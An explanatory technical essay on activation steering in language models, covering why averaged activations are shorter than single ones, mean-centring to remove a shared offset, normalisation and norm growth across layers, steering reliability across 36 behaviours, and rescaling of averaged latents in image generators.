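# Why averaged activations are too short, and why adding them takes a network outside its natural activations

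## What is a mean vector, and how is it put into a network?

A mean vector is the average of many internal states of a neural network, or the difference between two such averages. Researchers use mean vectors to represent concepts. For example, subtracting a language model's average state on friendly text from its average state on hostile text gives a rough direction for hostility. Adding that direction to the model's state while it runs tends to make the output more hostile. This method is called activation steering, or steering. Much of its appeal is that it needs no retraining and fairly few examples.

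The method has two problems. The average of many state vectors is usually much shorter than any of them, and adding a vector to a state may create one that the network never produces on its own. People often treat these as one problem. Telling them apart takes a little linear algebra and a few facts about transformers, the networks behind most current language models.

### Activations and the residual stream

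A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token. That list, treated as a vector, is an activation. (Some papers use the word for a single number in the list.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes how these lists change from layer to layer. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, then alternate with MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately. Each layer computes its output from the current vectors and adds it to them rather than overwriting them. The running total, which is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries per token in small models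 and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and so does a vector that a researcher adds.

The activations x₁ = (2, 1, 2) and x₂ = (2, 2, −1) are small enough to show the arithmetic. The norm of a vector, written ‖x‖, is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For x₁ that is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and x₂ also has norm 3. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, which here gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. The cosine is the dot product divided by both norms, here 4/9 or about 0.44. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so x₁ and a copy of x₁ ten times as long have a cosine of 1.

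### Making a mean vector

Say that x₁ and x₂ come from texts that show some concept, and that y₁ = (−1, 2, 2) and y₂ = (1, 2, −2) come from texts that do not. All four have norm 3. The plain mean vector is

μ₊ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n = (2, 1.5, 0.5)

and the difference of means, with μ₋ = (0, 2, 0) as the average of the contrasting examples, is

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, −0.5, 0.5).

The norms have already dropped, to about 2.5 for μ₊ and 2.1 for v. With thousands of dimensions the drop can be far larger.

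The second entry, which is positive in all four activations, shows why subtraction is needed. It is a shared offset, a component common to nearly all activations at a layer, and doesn't reflect a concept. μ₊ contains all of this offset, while v has lost most of it. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) show in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* that the offset can be large enough to hide the concept in a real model. They averaged activations of GPT-2 XL (an OpenAI model from 2019) over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then ranked the model's vocabulary by dot product with each average. The top five words were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, "enchanted" and "mystical" ranked highest for the fantasy vector, and "humankind" for the science-fiction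 vector.

Researchers commonly subtract either the mean of general text, as here, or the mean of examples chosen as opposites. For example, they might subtract the mean for requests that a model answers from the mean for requests that it refuses. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version with contrasting examples as the most widely used way to compute a steering vector. Either choice removes whatever the two sets have in common, which is usually the purpose, but it also makes v depend on the contrast the researcher chose.

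### Replacing, adding, and adding several

A researcher with a mean vector can do three rather different things with it.

One way to put a mean vector into a network is to replace an activation h with the mean (h ← μ). This is mostly used as a diagnostic. If the output barely changes, the particular content of that activation mattered little for the task. Replacement removes everything specific to the token at that point, and later layers receive the mean unchanged. If the mean is abnormally short, so is the activation they receive.

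Steering instead adds the vector and keeps the original activation:

h ← h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. Here a short v is no obstacle in itself, because α can make up for it. Jorgensen and colleagues used a factor of 60 when they steered GPT-2 Small towards a story genre at layer 3, and a factor of 3 in an example with Llama-2 7B, a larger Meta model, at layer 25. Those two factors say almost nothing about which intervention was stronger. The comparable quantity is the relative strength, the norm of what goes in divided by the norm of what was there:

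r = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖.

In the toy example, adding v to y₂ with α = 1 gives r ≈ 2.1/3 ≈ 0.71. The activation becomes (3, 1.5, −1.5). Its cosine with v, which can serve as a concept score, rises from 0 to 0.58, and its norm rises from 3 to about 3.7. Addition causes trouble because the sum may be an activation that never occurs naturally in the network, even when the old activation and the added vector are each unremarkable.

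Researchers also add several vectors at once, either for several concepts at one layer or for one concept at many layers. Each addition can look harmless alone even when the total is large. Four mutually perpendicular vectors with r = 0.25 each have a combined r of 0.5, by Pythagoras' theorem. If all four point the same way, the combined r is 1, which means their sum is as long as the activation itself. Additions at different layers also accumulate, because the residual stream carries the earlier ones forward.

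Researchers also differ in where they add the vector. Jorgensen and colleagues added theirs only at the last token, in a single layer. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) say in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that researchers usually steer every token position in the prompt and the response, at one layer. Results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable, even at the same r.

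### What layer normalisation does to length

A vector of the wrong length may not disrupt a transformer, because transformers have normalization layers that rescale activations.

Before an attention or MLP layer computes anything, most current models normalise its input. The older operation, LayerNorm, subtracts from each entry the average of the vector's own entries, then divides by their standard deviation. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, restate this geometrically: remove the component along (1, 1, …, 1), then rescale what is left to length √d, where d is the number of entries. (They call the removed component the "mean vector", which has nothing to do with averaging over examples.) RMSNorm, which Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, call the de facto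 standard, skips the subtraction and only rescales:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

This gives roughly (1.15, 0.58, 1.15) for (2, 1, 2), and exactly the same for (20, 10, 20). The model then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift. These learned numbers noticeably change the vector's direction. Gupta and colleagues measured the average angle between the activation and the output of the first normalisation in each block, and found values from 11 degrees in the open model Pythia-6.9B to 49 degrees in GPT-Neo 1.3B, also open. But the learned numbers are the same for every input, so they cannot restore the length that the rescaling removed.

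The normalised copy goes only into the layer. The residual stream keeps its length, as a formula from McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, makes explicit:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + F(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

where F stands for the attention and MLP computation of block l. They conclude that this computation depends on the direction of the activation far more than on its scale.

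Length still has two indirect effects, and both follow from the formula. First, it changes the relative size of later updates. If someone replaces h with a copy one tenth as long, the next layer writes the same update as before, but that update is now ten times as large relative to the stream it joins. The old content therefore becomes a smaller share of the stream faster than it should. Second, length matters in steering because a layer receives the direction of h + αv, which depends on how long αv is relative to h. Doubling αv would change that direction considerably unless h doubled too, so r is a better measure of strength than α.

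### Lengths grow with depth

The denominator of r changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and in most models the norm grows with depth. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found growing norms, with extreme growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Finlayson and colleagues found steady, moderate growth on ordinary text in more recent models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, though some early and late layers were irregular. (They use "norm shrinkage" for a vector getting shorter as it passes through a layer. Here it means only the shortening that averaging causes.) *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that in many cases the norm increases by several orders of magnitude from the embedding to the last layers.

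Simple addition accounts for part of this growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) works through the case where all updates have the same size and are perpendicular to each other. The norm then grows with the square root of the number of updates, so the stream is 8 times as long after 64 updates as after one. If the updates all pointed the same way, it would be 64 times as long. An increase of several orders of magnitude must have another cause as well, such as later layers that write longer vectors or a very short embedding at the start.

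A length that is normal at one layer can therefore be far off at another, and the differences between models are even larger. Gupta and colleagues report a norm, averaged over layers, of about 12 for Llama-3-8B and about 812 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. A steering vector of length 10 therefore has r ≈ 0.8 in Llama-3-8B and r ≈ 0.01 in GPT-Neo. Some models are designed to stop the norm from growing across layers. The Beam model keeps it level by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of accumulated updates, and the designs that Zhang and colleagues propose hold it exactly constant.

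Activations within one layer have a fairly well-defined normal length, or norm. In high-dimensional space, vectors whose entries roughly follow a bell curve nearly all have about the same norm, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports that residual-stream activations fit this picture. The exceptions are mostly at the first token of a text, where McClendon and colleagues describe a few entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. An average norm that includes such tokens can be misleading.

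### Natural activations

The natural distribution at a layer is the distribution of activations that ordinary input produces there. Nobody has a formula for it, so researchers sample it. Finlayson and colleagues, for instance, used random token positions from two large text collections, FineWeb and The Pile. The natural distribution therefore depends on the layer and, to some extent, on the choice of text.

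An activation is off-manifold if it lies where natural activations almost never occur, whatever its norm. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth and possibly curved surface inside a larger space, like the surface of a ball in three dimensions. The term reflects a working assumption that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of a space with thousands of dimensions. They might instead form separate clusters, or a cloud with no clear edge, but "off-manifold" would still be usable as defined here.

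A test for whether an activation is out of distribution needs a cut-off. Vogels and colleagues reduce activations to their main directions of variation and measure how far an activation lies from the average of the target class, in units of the spread in each direction. They count anything beyond the 95th percentile of those distances as out of distribution, so about one in twenty of the genuine activations used to set the cut-off fails the test. Their reference class is also narrower than the natural distribution, since it contains only prompts that show the wanted behaviour.

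To find out whether any of this harms the output, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i on the basis of the tokens before it. If every token got a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been guessing among four equally likely options each time. Higher is worse. Vogels and colleagues take low perplexity as a sign of plausible text, which is reasonable up to a point, but a text that repeats one phrase forever is easy to predict and also scores low.

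Whether a vector put into a network has a normal length is a separate question from whether it resembles a natural activation. Rescaling a random direction until its norm equals that of a natural activation, which is called norm matching, gives it a normal length, but the result still doesn't resemble anything the network produces from text. Scaling a natural activation by 1.5 gives it the wrong length, but the next layer receives the same input as before because the activation is normalised first.

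## Why is the average of many activations so short?

Averaging shortens vectors because the parts in which they differ cancel. In the toy example, x₁ = (2, 1, 2) and x₂ = (2, 2, −1) have third entries of opposite sign, so their mean is shorter than either. For vectors of equal length, the shrinkage depends only on the number of vectors and how closely their directions agree.

### The length of a mean

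Take n vectors of norm a. The squared norm of their mean x̄ is the dot product of x̄ with itself. Multiplying it out gives one term for every ordered pair of vectors:

‖x̄‖² = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)

Of these n² terms, n are the dot product of a vector with itself, which is a². The other n(n − 1) involve two different vectors, and each equals a² times the cosine between them. If c is the average of those cosines, then

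‖x̄‖² = (1/n²) · [n·a² + n(n − 1)·a²·c]

and therefore

‖x̄‖ = a · √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)·c).

For x₁ and x₂, with a = 3 and c = 4/9, this gives 2.55, which is indeed the norm of their mean.

If the vectors are mutually perpendicular, c is 0 and the norm is a/√n, so the mean of a hundred such vectors is a tenth as long as each of them. If c is positive, the 1/n terms shrink toward zero as n grows, and the norm falls toward a√c. Because a squared norm is never negative, c must be at least −1/(n − 1), so with many vectors it can't be much below zero. The table gives the norm of the mean for vectors of norm 10.

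| Vectors averaged | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| limit | 0 | 2.2 | 5 |

Most of the shortening comes from the first few vectors. At c = 0.25, the mean of sixteen vectors is within 10% of its floor length, and adding a thousand more shortens it only slightly.

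Real activations differ in length, so a more general formula is useful. Let μ be the true mean, meaning the average over the whole distribution from which the examples come, and let V be the total variance, meaning the expected squared distance of a single example from μ. For n independent examples,

E‖x̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + V/n

where E stands for the expected value. With n = 1 this is the average squared norm of a single activation, ‖μ‖² + V. The true mean is therefore shorter than a typical activation whenever the activations vary at all. The equal-length case fits this too, with ‖μ‖² = a²c and V = a²(1 − c).

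The term V/n is noise. It makes a mean of few examples *longer* than the true mean, and the extra length has nothing to do with what the examples share. At a = 10, c = 0.25 and n = 4, the squared norm is 43.75, of which 25 belongs to the true mean and 18.75 is left-over variation. A difference of means collects noise from both sides:

E‖v‖² = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² + V₊/n₊ + V₋/n₋

If the true difference has norm 1, V is 75 in both sets, and each set has 100 examples, then the expected squared norm of the measured difference is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5, and more than half of that is noise. Even if the true difference were zero, the measured vector would have a norm of about 1.2. The noise may be larger in practice, because researchers often average over every token of a text, and neighbouring tokens are not independent examples.

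Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured both parts of the average squared norm, the squared norm of the mean and the variance, in six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. They ran about 739,000 sentences from a corpus of books through each model and grouped the resulting 12 million or so activations by token. In the sixth layer of a small BERT model, the average squared norm for the word "once" was 494.1, of which 239.9 was the squared norm of the mean and 254.2 was the variance. For "winked" the average squared norm was nearly the same, 485.6, but the two parts were 404.5 and 81.1. A typical activation of either word therefore has a norm of about 22, while the mean has a norm of 15.5 for "once" and 20.1 for "winked". Yamagiwa and Shimodaira connect this difference to meaning, because "once" has little content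 of its own and its activation depends more on the sentence around it.

Tokens with a shorter mean activation tended to have a larger variance. In the larger RoBERTa model, the two added up to almost exactly the same total for every token. This is not very surprising, because BERT and RoBERTa normalise the residual stream itself after each layer, which fixes the total. The relation was much looser in GPT-2, which does not normalise the stream itself. All six models have fewer than a billion parameters.

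### What counts as short in high dimensions

Even a mean with 70% of the usual norm can be unusual, because norms can vary very little in high dimensions.

Image generators turn a random vector into a picture. *Optimal Transport Maps for Distribution Preserving Operations on Latent Spaces* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the input is instead the midpoint of two random vectors. The paper explains why nearly all the random vectors lie in a thin shell. If a vector's d entries are independent and follow the same distribution, its squared norm is a sum of d independent terms. The sum's expected value grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, so its relative spread shrinks as d increases.

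In a standard Gaussian vector, each entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Llama-2 7B, such a vector has a squared norm of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Its norm is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The midpoint of two independent vectors of this kind has entries with half the variance, so its squared norm is about 2,048 and its norm is about 45. That norm is about 27 standard deviations below the mean for a single vector, so a random draw would almost never be that short.

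In two dimensions, the midpoint of two random vectors is not unusually short. A standard Gaussian vector has an average norm of 1.25 and the midpoint of two has an average norm of 0.89, but about a third of individual vectors are shorter than 0.89. Drawings on paper are therefore a misleading guide to higher dimensions, because they show many points in the middle of a cloud. With only 100 dimensions, the middle is already almost empty. Agustsson and colleagues sampled a million pairs of vectors in 100 dimensions, with uniform and with Gaussian entries, and found that the squared norms of the midpoints hardly overlapped with those of the original vectors.

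The centre of a Gaussian cloud is still its densest point, so a small region there is more likely to contain a given draw than a region of equal volume anywhere else. But almost no draws land close to the centre, because there is so little volume there compared with the volume further out. The mean can therefore be the best single summary of a cloud even though it is unlike every member of it.

The norms of real activations vary far more than the Gaussian figure of 0.7 in 64. Their entries are correlated, and a few directions can carry much of the variance, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and makes the shell thicker. If the variance lay evenly in only 20 directions, norms would vary by about 16%, and a midpoint would be about two standard deviations too short instead of 27. Averaging still shortens activations, but the Gaussian calculation can't show how unusual a short mean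 is in a real network.

### The shared offset

By the formula, averaging shortens activations less when their average cosine is large. Raw activations often have a large average cosine, for a reason that has little to do with concepts.

Jorgensen and colleagues measured the average cosine between pairs of activations from general text. In all four sizes of GPT-2 it was above zero at every layer, although in the two larger ones it started low and rose over the first few layers. It was also substantial in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and much lower, but not zero, in Llama-2 7B and 13B. A positive average cosine between activations from unrelated text means that the activations share an offset from the origin. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the squared norm of the overall mean is generally a larger share of the average squared norm in deeper layers. A raw mean from a late layer will therefore tend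 to be longer, relative to the activations it averages, than one from an early layer, whatever the examples were about.

Researchers haven't settled why networks develop this offset. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a blog post that preceded the paper, ojorgensen (2023) guesses that it preserves information about the amount of a feature. Normalisation removes length, so if activations were centred on zero, the next layer would receive the same input for half a unit of a feature as for five units. Adding a constant offset gives the two amounts different directions, which remain different after normalisation.

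Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation from a set of examples as a sum of three parts:

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction of the concept, αᵢ is how strongly example i expresses it, b is the shared offset, and vᵢ is everything specific to that example. If the vᵢ are independent and centred on zero, they cancel in a large average, leaving only the concept and the offset, ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average of the αᵢ.

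The length of a raw mean can be misleading. Suppose an activation of norm 10 is the sum of three perpendicular parts: an offset of norm 7, a concept part of norm 2 and a noise part of norm 6.9. With enough examples, the noise averages out and the raw mean has norm √(49 + 4) ≈ 7.3. The mean is then nearly three quarters as long as a normal activation, but its cosine with the concept direction is only 0.27. Subtracting the offset leaves a vector of norm 2 that points along the concept direction.

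Jorgensen and colleagues call this subtraction mean-centring. In place of b, they use the average over general text, assuming that the many different concepts in ordinary text contribute little to that average overall.

They tested the method in three settings. In one, GPT-2 Small had to complete 95 toxic comments, each cut off halfway. A centred vector made from affectionate texts reduced toxicity more than either the same vector without centring or the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". Since they tuned the settings of each method to minimise toxicity, a difference in length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In another, centred genre vectors made GPT-2 Small use more words typical of the target genre when it continued a story.

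The clearest numbers come from function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J, adding the centred mean gave 45.7% accuracy over six tasks, against 29.2% for the raw mean. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and it didn't reliably help most at the layers with the larger offset. The simple explanation doesn't easily account for this last result, since removing a larger offset should help more.

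The decomposition also has a weak spot in its treatment of noise. Averaging removes only what varies from example to example, and examples can have a good deal in common besides the concept. GPT-3.5 wrote the genre stories, 200 per genre from a single prompt, so they share a length, a style and the fact of being stories. None of that cancels. The blog post contains a nice illustration from GPT-2 XL. After subtraction of the general average, the words closest to the sports vector were "swirling", "clenched" and the like, which suggest dramatic prose more than sport. After subtraction of the average over stories of several genres, the list included "applause", "cheering", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". (The layer is in some doubt: the post gives layer 29 for centred word lists that the paper prints under layer 1.)

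ojorgensen argues that removal of the offset also accounts for part of the success of subtracting an opposite, as in "Love" minus "Hate". Such a pair has a side effect, though, which is that the result contains "less hate" as well as "more love", and these needn't be the same direction.

### Length as a measure of agreement

Once the offset is gone, the norm of a mean vector measures how well the examples agree. For examples of equal norm a, the average dot product between an example and the mean is ‖x̄‖², so the average cosine between them is ‖x̄‖²/(a·‖x̄‖), or

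average cosine with the mean = ‖x̄‖ / a.

If a mean is half as long as its examples, its average cosine with them is 0.5. The examples may not align closely even when each one expresses the concept well, because some concepts don't correspond to a single direction.

The days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, represent the seven days in a circle and the months of the year in another. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes a given number of days after another. Seven points spaced evenly round a circle have an average pairwise cosine of −1/6, measured from the centre. The formula then gives 1/7 − (6/7)(1/6) = 0, so the mean of the seven days is the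 centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

The mean of Saturday and Sunday lies between the two, at 90% of the circle's radius. The mean of Monday to Friday points towards Wednesday, at only 36% of the radius. A researcher who used this second mean as a "working day" vector would get a short vector that mostly represents Wednesday.

In tests mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence that the midpoint of Saturday and Sunday stands for something, such as late on Saturday night. They took tens of thousands of short web excerpts that end in the name of a day. At first, the activations for any one day had a scatter of 0.65 of the circle's radius, which is large given that neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean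 of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters with little between them. Explicit clock times shifted an activation by at most about 6 degrees towards a neighbouring day, while the days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. So even a mean of nearly normal length can lie in a gap between clusters here.

In the same experiment, part of the offset depended on the context. The preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days by roughly the same vector, but that vector differed from one text to another. Subtracting one global average can't remove these shifts, but subtracting the activations of two prompts that are identical except for the concept can, because the context is the same in both.

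Activations can also fall into two clusters. If half of them lie at u and half at −u, their mean is zero, and if the split is 70 to 30, the mean is 0.4u, which is in neither cluster. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim studied uncertainty with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. At an even split, their average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than for prompts that named one day with certainty, but they didn't move round the circle. An average over both clusters would have landed between the days and looked like a blend, so the researchers also analysed the clusters separately.

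A short mean therefore has more than one possible cause. Suppose a mean is a quarter as long as its examples. Every example might have a modest component along the concept and a large component of unrelated noise. Or 62.5% of the examples might point one way and 37.5% the opposite way, with no noise. Both cases give the same norm and the same average pairwise cosine, about 0.06. Adding the mean would be right for every example in the first case, but wrong for more than a third of them in the second.

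### Agreement and steering in 36 behaviours

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured agreement on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and compared it with how well steering worked. Each set is about one behaviour or attitude. The set on short-sightedness, for example, includes questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

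Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat twice on each question, once with the answer that shows the behaviour already filled in and once with the other answer. He recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token in both runs and took the difference. The mean of these differences over 250 questions is the steering vector, s. He then added s to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. He calculated the average change and counted the questions on which steering moved the gap in the wrong direction.

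The single differences were unremarkable. In every set, their norms formed one roughly symmetrical hump. The sets that were easy to steer had somewhat longer differences and more spread in absolute terms, but relative to the average norm in each set, the spread was about the same everywhere. What separated the sets was the ratio between the norm of a single difference and the norm of the mean:

M = (average of ‖Δᵢ‖) / ‖s‖

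where Δᵢ is the difference for question i. M is never below 1, because an average of vectors cannot be longer than the average of their norms (a case of Jensen's inequality). It equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. For the sets that were easiest to steer, the ratios centred near 2. For the hardest, the average was above 4.

If the norms within a set are about equal, these ratios can be converted to cosines. A ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5 between a difference and the mean, and about 0.25 between two differences, as in the worked example with a = 10 and a limit of 5. For a ratio of 4, these cosines are 0.25 and about 0.06. If 500 differences had no common direction, the ratio would be about 22, so even the stubborn behaviours have some common direction.

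Braun also measured the cosines between the differences and s directly. A higher average cosine had a statistically significant correlation with a larger steering effect and with fewer questions pushed the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports the same pattern. The norm ratio and the average cosine are nearly the same measurement, as the algebra above shows, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

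Agreement also determined how many examples a stable vector needed. Braun compared vectors from small random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs, and the sets that were easy to steer converged faster, as the noise formula predicts. With 100 examples, the formula gives an expected cosine with the true mean of about 0.985 at a ratio of 2 and 0.93 at a ratio of 4. In most of the 36 sets, the measured cosine at 100 pairs was above 0.9, though this is slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the vector they were compared with.

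The link with steering may be partly an effect of vector length. Braun added s at its natural length, with a multiplier of 1, and his overall steerability score is also a slope per unit of that multiplier. If two sets have single differences of similar length but ratios of 2 and 4, the second set gets a vector half as long, so its relative strength r is half as large. We would then expect a smaller effect even if both directions were equally good. The share of questions pushed the wrong way is better evidence about the directions, because lengthening a vector shouldn't usually change the sign of its effect. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets, and a useless direction would give 50%.

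Some of the cancellation may also be harmless. In sets with the answers A and B, the wanted answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the part of the activation that distinguishes the two letters has a plus sign in some differences and a minus sign in others. These form two opposite clusters, and averaging removes that part, as it should. But that part still makes the single differences longer relative to s, so some of a ratio of 4 may reflect the answer format rather than a confused representation of the behaviour.

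Braun's own explanation is that a single added vector is too simple for some behaviours, which the model represents in a way that no one direction approximates well. He notes that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one steering method. His comparison of different directions doesn't help to test this explanation. For the hard behaviours, the two groups of activations overlapped along s but separated with little or no overlap along other directions, which he found with two standard classifiers. But he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, some direction will nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

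Braun's variations of the prompt are harder for the agreement account to explain. He built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with an instruction to show the behaviour or with five worked examples. These additions made the differences agree much more closely. Without the filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough in most sets to give a vector with a cosine of at least 0.95 to the full one. But steering didn't improve. No kind of prompt was consistently best, and with every kind, between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way. Agreement probably rose without improving steering because the instructions differ between the two sides in much the same way for every question. That adds a common component to all the differences, which, like the shared offset, lengthens the mean without making it a better direction for the behaviour.

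## Does an average fail only because it is too short?

If an average failed only because it was too short, multiplying it by a suitable number would fix it. Researchers have tested this most clearly on image generators, where rescaling repairs nearly all the damage from averaging a few vectors but not from averaging many.

The people who train an image generator choose the distribution of its random inputs, called latents, so they know exactly what a normal input is. This distribution is usually a standard Gaussian. Nobody chose the distribution of a language model's activations, which share an offset, have correlated entries and sometimes form clusters. Results about latents therefore only partly apply to activations.

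### Midpoints between latents

Researchers often generate pictures from points between two latents to get a gradual transition from one image to another. On a straight line between the two, the pictures in the middle tend to be poor. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, traced this to the shortness of midpoints, which in 100 dimensions have a norm of about 7 instead of the usual 10. He proposed spherical interpolation, which follows an arc around the origin:

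slerp(x₁, x₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · x₁ + sin(tθ) · x₂] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the latents and t runs from 0 to 1. Halfway along, this equals the ordinary midpoint divided by cos(θ/2). Independent latents in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so θ is close to 90 degrees and the division multiplies the midpoint by about √2, which cancels the shrinkage.

Agustsson and colleagues derived a correction from this. If the weights in a sum of independent latents are tᵢ, each entry of the sum has Σtᵢ² times the original variance. For Gaussian latents centred on zero, dividing the sum by √(Σtᵢ²) therefore restores the original distribution exactly. They tested the correction on four generators, two of which had uniform latents and needed a slightly different correction, applied to each entry. They measured the results with the Inception score, which uses an image classifier and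 is higher for recognisable and varied pictures.

| Training images | Random latents | Midpoint of two | Midpoint of four | Midpoint of four, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 7.90 | 7.12 | 5.84 | 7.91 |
| Icons | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.45 | 3.69 |
| Bedrooms | 3.90 | 3.57 | 2.95 | 3.91 |
| Faces | 2.05 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.04 |

Spherical interpolation scored about as well as the exact correction. Straight-line interpolation did not always cause visible damage. For faces, Agustsson and colleagues could hardly tell the straight-line and corrected transitions apart, although the straight-line score at the midpoint of two latents had fallen by 17%. They suggest that a generator sometimes generalises well enough to handle latents that don't match its training distribution.

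In these experiments, the average failed only because it was too short. Rescaling the midpoint of independent Gaussian latents gives it the same distribution as a fresh latent, which corrects every other property along with the norm. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when a vector has the right norm but is unusual in some other way.

An average fails in an ordinary high-dimensional generator because the network has had no training on such short inputs, not because a short vector is defective in itself. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, trained generators on latents drawn much more often from near the origin. When they followed straight lines through the origin between latents on opposite sides, an ordinary generator produced garbage in the middle, while theirs produced a smooth transition. Latents near the origin gave what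 they call mean samples, such as very common-looking faces that look straight ahead. Ordinary generators also handled these lines in low dimensions, where short latents are common during training.

### Averages of several images

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, tested averages of up to 25 latents in Stable Diffusion 2.1. This diffusion model starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise step by step to produce an image. Running the process backwards, called inversion, gives a latent for an existing image. Latents in this model have 36,864 entries and a typical norm of 192.

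They inverted photos from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and averaged the latents of 3, 5, 10 or 25 photos from the same class. This gave 1,250 averages for each method. They then generated an image from each average and checked whether a classifier assigned the image to the right class.

They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A neural network converts each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the means and covariances of those features differ between the two sets. Identical sets score 0, and higher scores are worse.

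| Starting latent | Class accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 0.286% | 310 |
| Average rescaled to the typical norm | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Norm-aware optimisation | 44.0% | 93.0 |
| Method of Bodin and colleagues | 46.3% | 87.7 |

Norm-aware optimisation, an older method that searches for paths through latents of likely norm, took about 90 seconds per average. The other methods took a millisecond or less. Accuracy followed a similar pattern for interpolation between two images, at 3.9% with linear interpolation, 64.6% with spherical interpolation and 67.4% with the new method.

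Simple rescaling therefore accounts for 44.3 of the 46.0 percentage points that the best method gained over the plain average. The remaining 1.7 points may be noise, since the standard error of an accuracy near 45% on 1,250 images is about 1.4 points.

The comparison also can't show whether anything besides length matters. Latents in Stable Diffusion 2.1 have a mean of zero, so the method of Bodin and colleagues multiplies an average of n latents by √n. Rescaling to the typical norm multiplies the same average by whatever number gives a norm of 192. Both results point in the same direction and usually have nearly the same length.

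### The right norm and still a failure

Bodin and colleagues give a separate example of a latent that has a normal length but still fails. They made all its entries equal and scaled it to the most likely norm, which in Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes every entry about 1. Neither that model nor the newer Stable Diffusion 3 produced a proper image from such a latent. When they rescaled an ordinary random latent to the same norm, both models produced realistic images.

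The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the norm, so a constant vector with the same norm as a real latent has the same density. The constant vector is still atypical because its entries are all equal, whereas about half the entries of a real latent are negative and about 68% lie between −1 and 1.

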